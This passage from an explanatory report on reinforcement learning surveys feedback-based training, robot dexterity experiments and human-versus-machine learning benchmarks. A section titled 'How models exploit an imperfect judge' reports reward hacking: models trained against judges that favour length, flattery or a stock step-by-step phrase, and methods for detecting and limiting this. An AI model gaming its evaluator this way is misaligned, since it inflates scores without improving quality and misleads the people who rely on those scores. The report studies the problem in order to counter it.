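2. The training system collects feedback on it, such as an error log or a correct solution.
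3. A copy of the model reads the feedback and goes through the original answer, calculating at each point how probable it now considers each possible next word.
4. Training moves the original model, which hasn't seen the feedback, towards the copy's probabilities.

The copy's input includes the feedback, so it can identify where the answer went wrong, and one comment produces a correction at every word. Training also makes an early choice less likely if it led to a passage where the copy's predictions differ strongly from the original model's.

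Agrawal and colleagues prove that earlier versions of the method could make a model worse even when moving it towards a better copy. In an invented example, a model has three possible answers, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. It gives them with probabilities of 5%, 75% and 20%, for an average of 0.425. The copy's probabilities are 50%, 1% and 49%, for a better average of 0.505. The most common earlier method begins by taking probability from the middling answer and giving about three quarters of it to the worthless one, so the average falls. The new method moves straight towards the copy's probabilities, so about 61% of the probability taken from the middling answer goes to the best one, and the average rises.

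They compared the method with the group-relative update and with the earlier method of learning from feedback. In four sciences, the feedback was one of the model's own successful answers. There, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 47.5% to 76.1%, while the other two reached 71.1% and 73.0%. In programming, where the model saw test logs, it solved 48.2% of problems with the method, and 40.5% and 46.7% with the other two.

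One experiment used 738 mathematics problems chosen because models almost never solved them. The group-relative update left the model unchanged, but the new method, with reference solutions as feedback, raised its scores on most of the mathematics tests. On AIME 2025, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 3.8 points higher than with the next-best method. Written feedback can therefore help a model learn from problems that it can't learn from by trial and error, provided someone has already solved them.

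All these results were scored by programs or against answer keys. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that human experts could provide the guidance, but they didn't test it on work without a checkable answer. Their proof also assumes that the copy does better on average after reading the feedback. If an editor's advice is wrong, or the model can't use it, training may teach the mistake.

### How models exploit an imperfect judge

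Training raises whatever the judge rewards, which may not be quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a model judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The bias can favour long answers, flattery or answers that claim to be correct. If training raises the bias without improving quality, the model has exploited the judge, which researchers call reward hacking.

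Motwani and colleagues measured this with stories. With a fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve. The stories became more repetitive, and a few contained stray words in other languages. They then trained models on one criterion each, such as a coherent plot. Performance on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

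Wu and colleagues found a similar problem on tasks with an external check. A reward model trained on code comparisons lowered one model's HumanEval score from 91.5% to 89.0%. Another reward model lowered the accuracy of four-sentence biographies from 70% to 65%, though it improved accuracy in the other three biography experiments.

Random mistakes do less harm than predictable ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a checker by the share of wrong answers it accepts, ρ₀, and the share of right answers it rejects, ρ₁. They replace each score R, which is 1 or 0, with

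corrected score = (R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

If 10% of wrong answers pass (ρ₀) and 30% of right answers fail (ρ₁), right answers score 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.1. Right answers still score higher, so training usually moves in the right direction, but more slowly. After correction, a pass counts as 1.5 and a fail as −0.17, which makes right answers average 1 and wrong ones 0. Their second correction needs only an estimate of ρ₁. They report that both corrections brought models close to the mathematics performance reached with an error-free checker.

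These formulas assume that the checker makes mistakes at the same rate whatever the answer says. But Cai and colleagues cite a study in which model judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. A model can learn to write the phrase, and the checker then makes more mistakes as training continues. Cai and colleagues found in tests that their corrections still helped when the error rate varied with the answer, but the formulas no longer guarantee an unbiased score in that case.

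Motwani and colleagues compared several ways to make exploitation harder. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 chose each model's stories over the starting model's on two benchmarks.

| Training method | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric with absolute scores | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| The same, with randomly omitted criteria | 65.7% | 55.4% |
| Fixed rubric with paired comparisons | 69.6% | 68.2% |
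| Criteria added over time, absolute scores | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Criteria added over time, paired comparisons | 73.9% | 69.3% |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 50.5% | 55.0% |

Paired comparisons accounted for most of the improvement on stories. On HealthBench, adding the criteria over time mattered more, perhaps because a judge can give reliable absolute scores when a criterion is easy to check. The standard penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how much a model can exploit the judge, but it also limits how much the model can learn, and it removed almost all the benefit on FictionBench.

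Other precautions act before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing faulty rubrics before any model trains on them, as well as averaging several reward models. Yang and colleagues had a model audit their tasks and rejected those that an AI system could pass by a shortcut. A critic that keeps learning also helps. Over three rounds of programming, the share of test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42% to 34% for a fixed critic but stayed above 39% for one that kept training.

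Developers can watch for exploitation by having a stronger judge mark the same answers. If the stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, a constant bias can't explain the difference, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three leading models from different companies and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Each model agrees with human graders in medicine and science about as well as they agree with one another. Such a panel can expose a small judge's weaknesses, but it would miss any that all three models share.

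### Whether judging is easier than doing

All these methods need a judge that can recognise better work than the model usually produces. Motwani and colleagues define the gap between judging and doing as

gap = average quality of the answer a model picks from N of its own − average quality of one answer

In one experiment, models wrote several stories and chose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more than half the time, even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

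Even a weak judge can produce a positive gap. If story quality is normally distributed, a perfect judge choosing the best of eight stories would pick one that is, on average, 1.4 standard deviations better than the mean. A judge whose scores correlate with quality at only 0.3 would still gain 0.4 standard deviations. Repeated training can build on these small gains, but it also gives the model more chances to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

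Judging is easiest when a reader can see everything that matters or can check the work against something outside the model. Following a proof is often easier than finding one, and running a program is easier than writing it. Quality is harder to judge in fiction. Motwani and colleagues cite only moderate agreement among expert readers, with a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

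Judging an answer can stop being easier than producing one when the judge lacks the necessary knowledge. A model that has learned a false birth date may write it in a biography and then approve it, unless it has an encyclopaedia to consult. Judging also stops being easier when quality depends on what happens later. A plan for entering a new market takes an hour to read, but its success depends on how customers and competitors respond. A rubric can reward the qualities that experienced managers look for in a plan, but those qualities may not predict profit.

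### Whether a system can surpass the authors of its rubric

People can often recognise work that they couldn't produce, so the people who write a rubric don't need to be as good at the task as the system trained on it. A system might also meet every criterion at once, which even experts usually fail to do. Motwani and colleagues used a copy of the starting model as the judge, and people preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's. A judge's feedback can therefore train a model to write better than the judge does. However, the trained model won only 40% of comparisons with an untrained model twice its size, up from 12% before training.

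That result doesn't show that a system can surpass human experts, because the starting model was small and its stories had a lot of room for improvement. None of these studies compares a trained system with the people who wrote its criteria. Researchers could make that comparison by having the physicians who wrote a medical rubric answer the same questions as the model, and having other physicians judge both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them.

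The harder problem is that a rubric gives no credit for a good strategy that its authors consider a mistake. Silver and Sutton raise the same objection to expert judgement. Training on a rubric can teach a system to carry out human ideas more consistently than people do, and perhaps to combine them in new ways, but developers need real-world results to find out that one of those ideas is wrong.

Testing a rubric against eventual results may take far fewer finished cases than training on those results directly. By the usual statistical standards, a developer needs about 85 finished cases to detect a correlation of 0.3 between a rubric's scores and eventual results, and past records may already supply them. But the correlation may weaken once a model has learned to write plans that score well, so the developer has to test the rubric again on the model's own plans. That could take years if the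 plans are for a new business.

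## Robot experiments and human dexterity

A robot that tries to plug in a cable gets clear feedback within seconds, but making many attempts is difficult. A physical robot can't practise faster than real time, and somebody usually has to pull the cable out again before the next try. Attempts also wear out the hardware and can be unsafe, as Xue, Xu and colleagues point out in *WorldSample* (2026). Robot experiments therefore test whether trial and error can work with few attempts when each one is easy to judge.

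Preparing a robot's attempts at a task can take much longer than making them. *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, reports that two hours of training produced 15 minutes of robot data, with the rest of the time taken up by resets and other overhead. At that rate, one robot would need about two and a half years to make a million ten-second attempts.

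### Why robots learned to walk first

Developers can avoid most of this physical practice by training robots in a physics simulator. In 2019, OpenAI used about 13,000 years of simulated practice to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. A thousand physical hands working day and night would have needed 13 years to get that much practice.

Reinforcement learning in simulation has worked very well for walking and navigation but less well for handling objects, according to *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026). Part of the reason is probably that handling objects is harder to simulate. Simulating a walking robot mainly requires knowing the robot's own body, which the manufacturer can measure, and how its feet meet the ground. A hand touches different objects in different tasks, and whether a grip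 holds can depend on details nobody has measured.

Suppose a gripper with two fingers lifts a cup that weighs half a kilogram. Friction holds the cup up only if

2 × μ × squeeze of each finger ≥ weight of the cup

where μ, the coefficient of friction, describes how well the surfaces grip each other. The cup's weight is a force of 4.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, each finger has to squeeze with at least 4.9 newtons. If the real cup is wet and μ is only 0.3, each finger needs 8.2 newtons, so a policy that learned to squeeze with 6 will drop it. Researchers call such a loss of performance between simulation and a physical machine the sim-to-real gap.

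NVIDIA's research digest *R²D²* describes a common remedy, which is to vary properties such as mass and friction during training. The policy then has to work across the whole range. But if the friction coefficient μ can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the policy must squeeze with at least 12.3 newtons to be sure of holding the object, which suits a steel mug but may crush a paper cup. A policy that could feel the cup start to slip could begin gently and squeeze harder only when necessary.

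Soft materials are harder still, because no short list of numbers can describe a crumpled towel the way six numbers describe a rigid cup's position and orientation. Simulators are improving, and NVIDIA's latest robot simulator, Isaac Lab 3.0, can represent cables, cloth and hands with many joints, according to the South Korean newspaper 세계일보 (*엔비디아, 로봇 정밀 손작업 가르치는 AI 공개…시연 5회에 성공률 95%*). The company says developers once used simulation mainly to teach humanoids to walk and roll, and now use it for fine hand work too.

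Handling objects also gives an untrained robot fewer successes to learn from than walking does. A robot learning to walk can be rewarded for every extra centimetre it covers before it falls, but an arm moving at random will almost never pick up a table leg, bring it to the right hole and screw it in.

### Practising from the middle of a task

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues deal with this problem by changing where practice starts. Their method, OmniReset, begins each simulated attempt in one of four kinds of situation:

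- The object is on the table and the gripper is somewhere else in the workspace.
- The gripper is at the object, open or closed.
- The gripper already holds the object in mid-air.
- The object is at or near its goal, such as a peg partly inside its hole, with the gripper close to it or touching it.

A program generates these situations from about 1,000 possible grips on the object, and nobody has to demonstrate the task. Every task uses the same reward, which includes a bonus for success, credit for bringing the gripper to the object and the object to its goal, and penalties for jerky or unsafe movements.

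Like the clicks of the combination lock, starting near the goal lets the learner settle one choice at a time, here from the last to the first. OmniReset mixes all four kinds of start throughout training rather than working backwards in strict order, and the algorithm gradually learns which early positions lead to the later ones.

Training produced some techniques that nobody had designed. To put a drawer into a cabinet, the simulated robot never took a firm hold of the drawer but flipped it over repeatedly and pushed it in. To screw in a table leg, it pressed the leg against the table to get a better grip before twisting. Performance also kept improving as the researchers added simulated copies, whereas they say that standard methods soon stop benefiting because they revisit the same few situations.

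OmniReset covers only tasks in which the robot moves one rigid object to a goal, which excludes towels and cables. The simulated policy also knew the exact position of every object, which a real robot has to work out from camera images. The researchers therefore trained a second policy to imitate the first from images and ran it on a real arm without further practice. It tried again after mistakes and did much better than a policy trained only by imitation, but the researchers claim only "non-trivial success rates" on real hardware. Longer practice in simulation can thus produce real skills, but it hasn't closed the gap between simulation and real hardware.

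### Demonstrations, corrections and practice

The alternative is to practise on the physical robot, starting from something better than random movement. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The model first learned by imitating people who operated robots remotely. According to the company, such imitation easily gets a robot to succeed half the time, which is plenty for trial and error to build on.

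Reliability is much harder to achieve by imitation. If the robot puts its gripper slightly in the wrong place, it ends up in a situation that the demonstrations didn't cover, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake. The company's training method, Recap, therefore adds two more sources of experience. An expert watches the robot work and takes control when it goes wrong, which shows it how to recover from its own mistakes. The robot also practises alone and learns from whether each attempt succeeded.

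To find out which movements mattered, Recap trains a value function, a network that estimates how many more steps the robot needs to finish. Suppose the estimate is about 200 steps when a robot making espresso reaches for the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee. The robot grips the handle at the wrong angle, and the estimate rises to 350. The rise identifies the grip as the mistake, even though the failure comes later, when the portafilter won't fit into the machine.

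The model then trains on both good and bad movements, each labeled according to how the estimate changed. It learns what movements with each label look like. When the model is deployed, the developers prompt it for movements with good labels, so it can do better than the average of its training data.

In espresso making, adding experience from the robot more than doubled both the success rate and the number of drinks per hour. The company reports success rates above 90% on the stages of its tasks. The system also made espresso from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home, and assembled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory.

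The extra experience included corrections and independent practice, so trial and error alone did not cause the doubling. Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned the model separately for each task. The results are good evidence that practice makes a robot faster and more reliable at a job it already roughly knows, but they don't show that it can learn one job by practicing another.

### Precise skills from minutes of data

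In its later experiment with the 15 minutes of data, Physical Intelligence made the learning problem much smaller. The large model could already pick up a plug or a screwdriver, but it often failed at the last millimetre. The company trained it to output an "RL token", a compact summary of its information about the scene, and then kept it fixed. A small network takes this summary and the large model's proposed movement as input, and learns to correct the movement. A second small network estimates how good each movement is. Both are small enough to run on the robot and be updated hundreds of times per second.

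Training penalises corrections that depart far from the large model's suggestion, unless the second network predicts that they will do better. It also hides the suggestion from the small network some of the time, because otherwise that network might just copy it.

The company tested the method on driving a 3-millimetre screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a power cord. It reports that the most precise stages became up to three times faster. The median time to plug in the Ethernet cable fell from 228 time steps to 66, while a person operating the robot remotely took 146. Half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than every human demonstration in the data.

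This result is a strong counterexample to the idea that RL needs too many attempts to be useful on physical machines. However, remote operators work through the robot's cameras and grippers, so outperforming them doesn't mean outperforming a person who plugs in the cable by hand. Most of the robot's skill came from the large model, and the practice covered one short stage in which the robot could see the result immediately.

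### Learning when objects start in many places

A robot that has practised with a plug in one place may fail when somebody moves the plug. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that RL on physical robots has achieved its best results when the starting positions varied by only centimetres, so that a few attempts could cover them all. In a simulated task, a standard RL method succeeded in 84% of attempts with a narrow range of starting positions and in none with a wide one. HIL-SERL, a similar method in which a person steps in to help during training, reached 94% with the narrow range and only 2% with the wide one.

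Their own method uses the fact that failures tend to cluster. One of their policies succeeded 86% of the time overall, but 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. If all positions are equally likely, it succeeded about 47% of the time in that quarter and 99% of the time elsewhere. A person who spread further demonstrations evenly would therefore give three quarters of them from positions that the robot already handles almost perfectly.

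Training starts with 100 demonstrations from evenly spread positions. In each later round, the robot makes 50 attempts without help. The operator then supervises more attempts, usually another 50, placing the objects where the robot has just failed or far from any position tried before. If the robot drops something, correcting it teaches it how to pick the object up again but not how to avoid dropping it, so the operator also demonstrates the whole task from the same starting position.

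The robot learns its movements only from people. Its own attempts, including failures, train a value function, which the robot uses to pick the best of several possible movements. Ankile and colleagues found that the robot performed worse when it also imitated its own successful attempts.

The complete method raised final success rates by 10 to 34 percentage points over standard imitation with corrections on three real tasks with widely varied starting positions. These results come from 2,550 test attempts that started from positions outside the training data. The person and robot together completed 98% of the supervised attempts, so a company could collect the data while the robot did useful work.

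The demonstrations for these tasks typically took 10 to 19 seconds each, so the first 100 contain about 17 to 31 minutes of movement, which is very little data for a broad range of positions. But a person placed the objects and watched throughout, and the trial-and-error part only chose among movements the robot had learned by imitation. The experiment shows how to use human time efficiently more than it shows that robots don't need it.

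### Getting more out of each physical attempt

Xue and colleagues instead generate several artificial attempts from each real one. They slightly change the robot's movements and use a video model to predict what its cameras would have shown. A second model classifies each artificial attempt as a success or failure. To limit the damage from wrong predictions, they balance artificial successes and failures and rely less on both while the robot's policy is still uncertain.

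They compared this with their version of HIL-SERL on a real arm. Both methods started from 20 demonstrations of each task.

| Task | HIL-SERL, success | WorldSample, success | HIL-SERL, training time | WorldSample, training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 84% | 95% | 30 min | 24 min |
| Insertion | 63% | 95% | 60 min | 30 min |
| Sorting | 66% | 95% | 75 min | 50 min |
| Picking and placing | 55% | 84% | 110 min | 100 min |
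| Assembly | 10% | 42% | 140 min | 120 min |

Average success rose from 56% to 82%, but assembly still failed more than half the time. A rival method that relies more on imagined experience averaged 69% after about nine hours of training per task.

Real attempts were essential for the video model too. Training it on demonstrations alone helped little, but training it on the robot's own attempts cut its squared prediction error per pixel by a factor of about 87 (19.4 decibels). People rarely drop things when they demonstrate a task, so their recordings show little of what happens when something goes wrong. This result supports the earlier worry that a world model trained on past records will be least reliable about actions that nobody has tried.

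In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead tried to get more feedback from each attempt. They trained a model that watches a robot and rates its progress from 0 to 1 at every moment, so a robot that lifts a cup and then drops it still gets credit for the lift. Most robot datasets contain few failures, so they created failures in a simulator. They shifted the target so that the gripper closed on air, turned off collision avoidance, or shook an object loose while the arm carried it. With existing recordings, this gave them 27,000 attempts.

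On simulated attempts, the model's ratings differed from the correct ones by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.23 for the best earlier model. On DROID, a set of recordings from real robots, its average error was 0.26, about three times as large, so the model has a sim-to-real gap too. When Fang and colleagues added its ratings to the usual success signal in a simulated RL experiment, they described the results only as "competitive or improved". Better partial credit may help robots learn, but this is weak evidence that it makes a large difference.

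### Brooks's argument about touch

All of these robots rely mainly on cameras and on sensors that measure their joint positions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025) that because of this, today's humanoids will not become skilful with their hands, however much companies spend on training them.

He begins with three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, he says, engineers first put the raw signal into a form that kept what mattered. Speech recognition, for instance, uses techniques from telephone engineers, who had worked out what a listener needs to understand a distant speaker. People have long been able to record and transmit sound, images and words, but nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

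Human hands depend heavily on touch. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

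Companies such as Tesla and Figure train humanoids on videos of people at work, which don't record touch or force. Brooks concludes that these companies are collecting the wrong data. He expects it to take more than ten years before anyone profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

This argument applies mainly to learning from video. RL can partly avoid the problem because a robot with touch sensors collects its own touch data as it practises and doesn't need recordings of what people felt. RL can also work with simulated touch. The NVIDIA digest describes VT-Refine, in which a two-armed robot learned an assembly task from 30 real attempts and then practised by RL in a simulated copy of its surroundings. NVIDIA reports that this practice improved success on the real robot by about 40% with touch and vision, and by about 20% with vision alone.

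But practice can't replace a missing sensor. Suppose two grips look identical to a camera, but one is firm and the other is about to slip, and each happens half the time. The robot should lift in the first case and grip again in the second. With vision alone, it will choose correctly only half the time, however many attempts it makes and however it is trained. It might get round this by lifting the object slightly and watching whether it slips, but that takes time.

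The woman in the match films did eventually light the match, so the films support a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks draws. Her case suggests that losing fingertip touch makes such a task slow and clumsy but not impossible, though she could still feel with the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice.

Brooks also objects that an RL policy chooses each action from current sensor readings, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. This is a fair criticism of the simplest policies, but developers can give a policy a memory or a separate planner. For example, OmniReset's simulated policy receives data from the last five time steps, and other systems use a language model to divide a long task into stages.

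### Lighting a match with GR00T 2

In November 2026, NVIDIA presented GR00T 2, a robot model that predicts what its cameras will show over the next few seconds and the movements that will produce it. According to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026), the company trained it on 402,730 hours of video from workers' head-mounted cameras, 10,184 hours of people using hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of remotely operated robots. Most of the model's general skill came from recordings like these rather than from scored attempts.

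NVIDIA tested it on 50 tasks that the robot had not practised. Without demonstrations, it succeeded in 40% of attempts on average and completed 40 of the tasks at least once. With one demonstration per task it succeeded in 71% of attempts, and with five it succeeded in 95%. The five demonstrations together lasted less than three minutes, and fine-tuning took about half an hour on a gaming graphics card.

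These averages overstate how well the robot would do on an arbitrary new task. Infobae, citing TechRepublic, reports that NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those on which the robot had already passed 80% after five demonstrations, so the 95% figure was bound to be high. The improvement from no demonstrations to five is more informative, although the same selection may also have exaggerated it.

Another of NVIDIA's tests bears on Brooks's claim about video. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the company varied the amount of human video in training and tested the results on 72 tasks. Success on a real robot with two jointed hands rose from 50% with none of the video to 70% with all of it. Robots can therefore learn something useful about handling objects from video without touch, even if it leaves out much of what people feel.

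The hand manufacturer ROBOTERA (2026) reports that a robot using GR00T 2 and two of the company's hands struck a match, lit a lamp and put the match in water in 75% of attempts. The robot made banana yogurt in 60% of attempts and scooped granola in 80%. People had demonstrated these tasks while wearing DexUMI, a hand exoskeleton that records force at the fingertips as well as movement. Developers have therefore begun to record a small part of what skin senses.

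GR00T 2 doesn't yet process direct touch data, according to Infobae. If so, the recorded forces don't explain the match, and the robot relied on vision and on movements that people had shaped with their own sense of touch. That counts against the strongest reading of Brooks, that robots without touch can't learn such tasks. But the model sometimes overlooks small errors, such as a half-turned screw, which is the kind of mistake he would expect. ROBOTERA gives no times, so nobody can compare the robot's speed with the woman's seven seconds.

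### How far robots are from human hands

In these experiments, robots learn their broadest skills by imitation, while trial and error mostly makes skills they already have faster and more reliable. Physical Intelligence expects this to continue, with demonstrations defining new behaviours and the robot's own experience perfecting them. It also thinks such experience might eventually take robots beyond human performance, which imitation alone is unlikely to do.

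Robots still perform a much narrower range of tasks than people do. Brooks cites a list by his colleague Benjie Holson of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. GR00T 2's 50 tasks are an advance on training a robot for one task at a time, but they are a selected sample, and most needed demonstrations to become reliable. A humanoid that had to wipe up a spill with a towel under its foot succeeded in less than half of its attempts. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* acknowledges that a model still needs fine-tuning when developers move it to a robot with a different body.

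A robot that has practised one precise movement can perform it faster than a remote operator, but longer jobs can involve a lot of waiting. GR00T 2 does best on longer jobs when a language model divides the work into stages and checks progress. With this setup, the robot waited an average of more than seven seconds between decisions when sorting rubbish, as long as the woman in the film took to light her match.

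GR00T 2 was also most reliable with the language model's help, assembling a toy plane, a tractor and a car from scattered parts in 97 or 98 of every 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 84 without it. That is impressive for a laboratory, but a factory making 1,000 such toys a day would still have 20 to 30 failures daily. At a 97% success rate, a job that required ten assemblies in a row would succeed about 74% of the time.

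The remaining failures are slow to learn from because they are rare. A robot that succeeds 97% of the time fails about once in 33 attempts, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails once in 1,000. With ten-second attempts and as much overhead as in the Ethernet experiment, the more reliable robot would fail about once every 22 hours. A thousand robots at work would produce many more failures to learn from, without extra practice time. NVIDIA says that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn is already using GR00T 2 to automate server production, where such failures would occur during ordinary work.

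## Comparisons of human and machine learners

People learn many skills from far fewer attempts than reinforcement learning usually needs. A learner driver may pass the test after fifty hours of driving without ever crashing, so they must be learning in some way other than repeating rewarded actions. To find out how, researchers have given people and machines the same unfamiliar games and compared how much practice each needed.

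### Atari games

DeepMind's 2015 Atari program practised each game for about 924 hours, while the professional tester whose scores served as the human benchmark had practised for two. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) highlights Frostbite, a game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo and must get inside before freezing. The program reached less than 10% of the tester's score in this game.

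*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) recorded how quickly people improved at several of these games. Beginners played well within minutes, while the best programs of the time needed hundreds of hours. In Frostbite, people started better if they first read the instructions or briefly watched someone else play. Lake and colleagues added that a person who knows the game can immediately switch to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score. The program would have to train again, because it had learned which moves earn points but not how the game works.

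The difference in practice time soon shrank. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learns to predict the results of its moves and uses those predictions to search ahead. After about two hours of play on each of 26 games, its mean score was 194% of the human benchmark, raised by a few very high scores, and its median was 109%. The need for hundreds of hours of practice was therefore a limit of the 2015 algorithms, not of RL in general.

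EfficientZero also started with no prior knowledge, whereas the human tester had spent a lifetime watching things fall and collide. To measure how much such knowledge helps, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, redrew a simple game to hide familiar visual cues. When some of these cues were hidden, people took more than 20 minutes to finish the game, up from about 2.

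*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes a program with built-in knowledge that games contain objects, agents and goals. The program infers rules that explain what it has observed and uses them to choose what to try next. It learned 90 Atari-style games about as quickly as people did, though it received descriptions of the objects instead of raw images.

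### Games without instructions

All these programs learned one game at a time. Large language models, like people, bring general knowledge to a new game. ARC-AGI-3 is the main current test of how well they use that knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

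The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures. Players need only basic ideas, for example that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. Random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, so a player who doesn't work out the rules is unlikely to get far.

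The score depends on how many actions a model needs:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The human figure is the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. If it is 10, a model that takes 20 actions scores 25% on the level and one that takes 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number. Later levels count for more, so in a game with six levels, a model that finishes the first at the human pace and no others scores 1/21, or about 4.8%. The best score at launch, 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, is roughly what a model would get by doing this in one game in ten and finishing no levels in the rest.

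ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games doesn't mean that a typical person can. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. It tested 414 candidates and revised or dropped those that people found too hard. The replays in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show that people completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players solved one of these games, while only 2 of 14 solved another.

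The table shows how scores have changed. The semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, are harder than the public ones.

| Player | Games | Memory between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Public | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
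| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Semi-private | OpenAI's | 99.9% |
| Average human tester | Public | The person's own | 48% (OpenAI's estimate) |

### What a model remembers between moves

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same games but different set-ups. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

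OpenAI had found in July that this makes a large difference. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its recent moves and brief notes about them, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the set-up also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

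Memory also mattered more than how much the model reasoned before each move. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's set-up even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard set-up with maximum effort.

The title of that article overstates the case, though, because Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. With memory similar to that in Astra's 99.9% run, Sol reached only 38.3%, and on easier games. TNW is right that comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two tests.

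Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to "heavy prompt optimization". That phrase seems a poor description of the memory settings, which contain no advice about the games and which OpenAI also uses in its ordinary products. People also remember their earlier thoughts while playing, so OpenAI's set-up is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people. The standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies because it tests them all under the same conditions.

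Researchers at Duke University designed a set-up to help models with particular games. They developed it using three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the others. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that the models could see the games well enough and that engineering for known games doesn't carry over to new ones.

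*DiG-bench* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the conclusion about seeing. It reports a test of people and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five of the public games, rewritten as short strings of text. People no longer had an advantage in the number of steps, so some of that advantage may have come from visual and spatial reasoning. But the test covered only five games, and the rewriting changed their logic somewhat. *VISTA* (2026) studies how models view the games, testing a visual set-up with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ones.

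### What Astra's score says about learning

In OpenAI's set-up at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even on games the models could solve. Astra kept notes in a shorthand it had made up, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. In another test, where it could run code, it wrote a small program for each part of a maze game and checked its predictions against what happened. It had apparently worked out how the games operated, an ability Lake and colleagues had found missing in the Atari program.

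Astra saved actions by using a lot of computing. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each success. Using more computing to save actions could still be worthwhile for tasks with slow feedback, since a company can buy more computing but can't shorten the wait for each result.

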